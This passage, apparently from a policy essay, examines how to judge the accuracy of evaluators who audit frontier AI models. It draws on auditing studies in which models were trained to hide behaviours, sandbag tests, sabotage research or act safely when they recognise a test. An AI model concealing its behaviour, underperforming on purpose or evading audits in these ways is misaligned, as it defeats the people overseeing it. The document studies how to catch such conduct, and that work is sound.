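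Warnings are even harder to score than clearances. Suppose an evaluator warns about ten models, five of which are dangerous, and each dangerous model has a one in ten chance of causing harm. If the developer ignores the warnings, there is a 41% chance that at least one model causes harm and confirms a warning. If the developer adds safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the risk, that chance falls to 5%.

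Outsiders may not know that there was a warning. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can fix problems before the auditor publishes, so the final report may be favourable. Requiring evaluators to publish their first finding alongside the fix would preserve some of the evidence.

Models also change faster than results accumulate. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer may loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users to a different version. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore apply each verdict only to the version and use that the evaluator assessed. That is fair to evaluators, but a harm six months later may then not count against any verdict. By the tenth year of the table, the models and tests from the first year would be long out of date.

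### Planting the faults

Researchers can hide a fault themselves and ask auditors to find it. Since they know the right answer, they can score the auditors immediately.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times, with up to ten guesses each time. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool. Averaged across tools, its success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the behaviour had been planted.

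That study couldn't measure false alarms because every model in it had a fault. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. After up to 160 hours, the team caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The researchers, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, caution that the sample is far too small to estimate detection rates.

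Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. One person working with an automated auditor found all three and cleared both harmless models mixed in with them.

People are much harder to catch than those three models. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions of them. Each of 25 auditors had 90 minutes per project, the full research record and AI assistance. When an audit of a sabotaged project was compared with an audit of an honest one, both picked at random, the auditor of the sabotaged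 project was more suspicious only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Auditors fully identified 17% of the planted faults. The best AI systems seem to have done somewhat better, although the difference could be due to chance.

Those auditors knew that half of the projects were sabotaged. If only one project in 100 were sabotaged, and the auditors made errors at the same rate, more than 98% of the projects they flagged would be honest.

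Detection rates in these studies range from 17% to 100%, depending on the fault and the evaluator, so no single number describes how good an evaluator is. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident. Planting faults is better suited to comparing evaluators, because a regulator can give them all the same faults.

The list of faults has to stay secret, and the rules for scoring have to be fixed in advance. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a test in which the scoring rules were settled before any models were trained and the list of faults was sealed before the AI auditor began work. One fault reversed the effect of a patient being unconscious, which changed the predictions for only about 1% of patients. The auditor found it in all three attempts,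 though an ordinary script found it too.

### Tests hidden in ordinary work

An evaluator that knows it is taking an exam may try harder than usual. Crime laboratories have the same problem, because their examiners generally know which samples are tests of their skill. In 2015 Houston's laboratory began slipping invented cases into its examiners' normal work.

A regulator could similarly arrange for a developer to submit a model with a planted fault as if it were an ordinary release. If it did this ten times, an evaluator that catches 80% of faults would find at least seven 88% of the time, while one that catches 40% would do so only 5% of the time. The regulator could therefore learn in a year or two how accurate an evaluator is, which might take more than a decade to learn from the record of disasters. It could then pay a bonus for accuracy. It would need to mix in harmless models too,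 or an evaluator could get a perfect score by failing every model.

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so ten tests would cost $3m to $6m per evaluator. It would be much cheaper to test embedded evaluators by inserting a few invented records of dangerous conduct among the logs they read. That would show whether they were reading carefully, but not whether they could get a model to reveal a hidden ability.

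The developer would have to help with either kind of test, and it has an interest in the result. A developer that liked having a lenient evaluator could warn it about the test, so an outside body, such as a government institute, would have to plant the faults without most of the developer's staff knowing.

### A second team, or a later one

Second opinions help, but less than one might hope. Shenoy and colleagues gave auditors half credit for partly identifying a fault. On that measure one audit scored 21.9% on average, the best findings of two audits scored 33.9%, and those of all three to six audits scored 47.0%. If auditors' mistakes were unrelated and every fault were equally hard to find, two audits would have scored about 39%. No audit found any part of 16 of the 33 faults. The combined scores also depend on someone being able to tell correct findings from wrong ones.

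Automated auditors can repeat a search more cheaply than human auditors can. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, found that a single AI agent discovered a model's planted goal 13% of the time. Running many copies and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Copies of one agent presumably share its blind spots, so combining different agents, or agents and people, would be better.

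A later team can have better tools. In the second stage of their exercise, Taylor and colleagues allowed the auditors to train the models on a few correct answers. The auditors then caught the underperforming model they had missed, although they still misjudged the three harmless ones. A regulator could retest models this way a year or two after evaluators cleared them, and hold back part of each evaluator's pay until the retest.

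Suppose a lenient report is worth $1m to an evaluator, the regulator re-examines one old model in four, and the new tests catch 80% of false clearances. The chance of exposure is then 20%, so the evaluator needs more than $5m at stake to be deterred. Few nonprofits could leave a deposit that large. It would also be unfair to punish an evaluator for lacking tools that didn't exist yet, so the regulator would first have to check whether a competent team with the original tools would have found the problem.

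Re-examination also depends on what the developer keeps. The later team needs the model and the filters, tools and instructions used with it, because these affect what the model could do.

### Counting the small failures

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the risk of a disaster that had hardly ever happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 1975 American study broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, which happen often enough to be counted, then estimated the probability of each and combined them.

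For AI, suppose a disaster requires three failures. A cleared model attempts something dangerous (one model in 20), the developer's monitoring misses it (one time in ten), and the containment around the model fails (one time in five). Together these produce one disaster per 1,000 models, as before. With thirty releases a year, models cleared by a careful evaluator would make an average of 1.5 dangerous attempts a year. If an evaluator were ten times worse at spotting such models, there would be 15 a year, and a year of incident reports would be enough to tell the two evaluators apart.

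The developer would have to report these attempts, which it has little reason to do without the discounts discussed earlier. The method also assumes, as Jackson and colleagues point out, that engineers can list the possible failures in advance. This is hard for an AI system that can do many things in many settings and whose errors may not be visible. The three failures in the example may also be related, since a model clever enough to evade monitoring is probably better at escaping containment. Disasters would then be more common than we would estimate from the count of small failures.

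### Paying evaluators to agree

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a way to reward honest reports without ever learning the truth. Their method, peer prediction, pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's report.

For example, suppose one model in five is dangerous, and two evaluators test the same model separately. Each reads the evidence correctly 80% of the time. An evaluator whose tests raise an alarm should think there is a 50% chance that the other's will too. If its own tests find nothing, it should put that chance at 24%. The regulator treats each report as the corresponding forecast and pays the evaluator $1m minus a penalty that grows with the square of the forecast's error. On average, the evaluator earns:

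| What its own tests show | If it reports an alarm | If it reports that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm | $750,000 | $680,000 |
| Nothing | $750,000 | $820,000 |

Each evaluator therefore earns about $70,000 more by telling the truth, as long as it expects the other to do so. But as *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains, truth-telling is only one of several equilibria, and uninformative ones can pay at least as well. If both evaluators call every model safe, each earns $945,000 per model, compared with an average of $798,000 if both are honest. Their clients would prefer that too. The reward for honesty is also small. If a lenient report were worth $1m to an evaluator, the regulator would have to increase the payments more than 14-fold to outweigh it.

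Later schemes don't reward uninformative agreement. In 2016 Victor Shnayder and three colleagues studied rules that pay reviewers according to how often their reports on the same item match, minus how often their reports on different items match. Two evaluators that always say "safe" would earn nothing, because their reports on different models would match just as often. Honest evaluators would agree on 68% of shared models, but their reports on different models would match only 56% of the time, so they would earn the difference.

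No such rule protects against errors that evaluators share. If a dangerous model recognises both evaluators' tests and behaves well, both will honestly report that it is safe and earn the higher payment. Suppose one evaluator then invents a better test and finds the danger. It knows that the other still uses the old test, which raises an alarm only 20% of the time, and only by mistake. Under the original scheme it would earn $750,000 by reporting the danger and $839,000 by keeping quiet, so the scheme would penalise the report that the public most needs.

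Researchers have mostly tried these ideas on AI models that judge one another:

- *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps another model to predict a third model's answer.
- In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 AI agents graded one another, and their grades matched the correct answers well on two standard tests. But the grades also shifted when agents could see who had written an answer, or when the order of the answers changed.
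- Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, could tell faithful answers from problematic ones 64% to 77% of the time, on the same measure by which Shenoy's human auditors scored 59%. They warn that AI systems evaluating one another could lose touch with the truth altogether.

The first two tests in the second study had known answers, so the researchers could tell that the grades were good. Evaluators of catastrophic risk would have no known answers to check their grades against.

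### Certifying the depth of the check

Brundage and colleagues avoid the problem by grading the audit instead of the verdict. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor saw and how easily the company could have misled it:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can detect | What it can't detect | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
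| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment | $0.3m–$0.6m | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas it didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1m or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
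| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the upper levels assume that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Judged by its length, Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI belongs at AAL-1. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, though it falls short of AAL-3, which would give auditors authority to examine anything.

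The levels use the second of Dulleck and Kerschbamer's conditions. Nobody can observe whether a cleared model would have caused a catastrophe, but a reviewer can check that the auditor spent four months on the audit, read the logs and repeated the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor with the same access redo some audits, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An auditor that claimed AAL-2 after doing AAL-1 work could then lose its accreditation within months.

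However, the levels mainly measure protection against a dishonest company, and an honest company can still be wrong about its own model. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. A high level could give readers false confidence if the tests behind it were poor.

The certificates' wording also makes them hard to disprove. A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion would still be true if the system helped with such an attack the following month. This wording protects careless evaluators as well as it protects careful ones from unfair blame.

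A certificate would be more useful if it also included how often the evaluator finds planted faults in blind tests. Suppose one model in five is dangerous and the evaluator raises no false alarms. If the evaluator finds seven in ten planted faults, its clearance lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7%, but if it finds two in ten, only to 17%. These figures assume that real dangers are as easy to find as planted faults, and nobody can check that assumption for the gravest risks.
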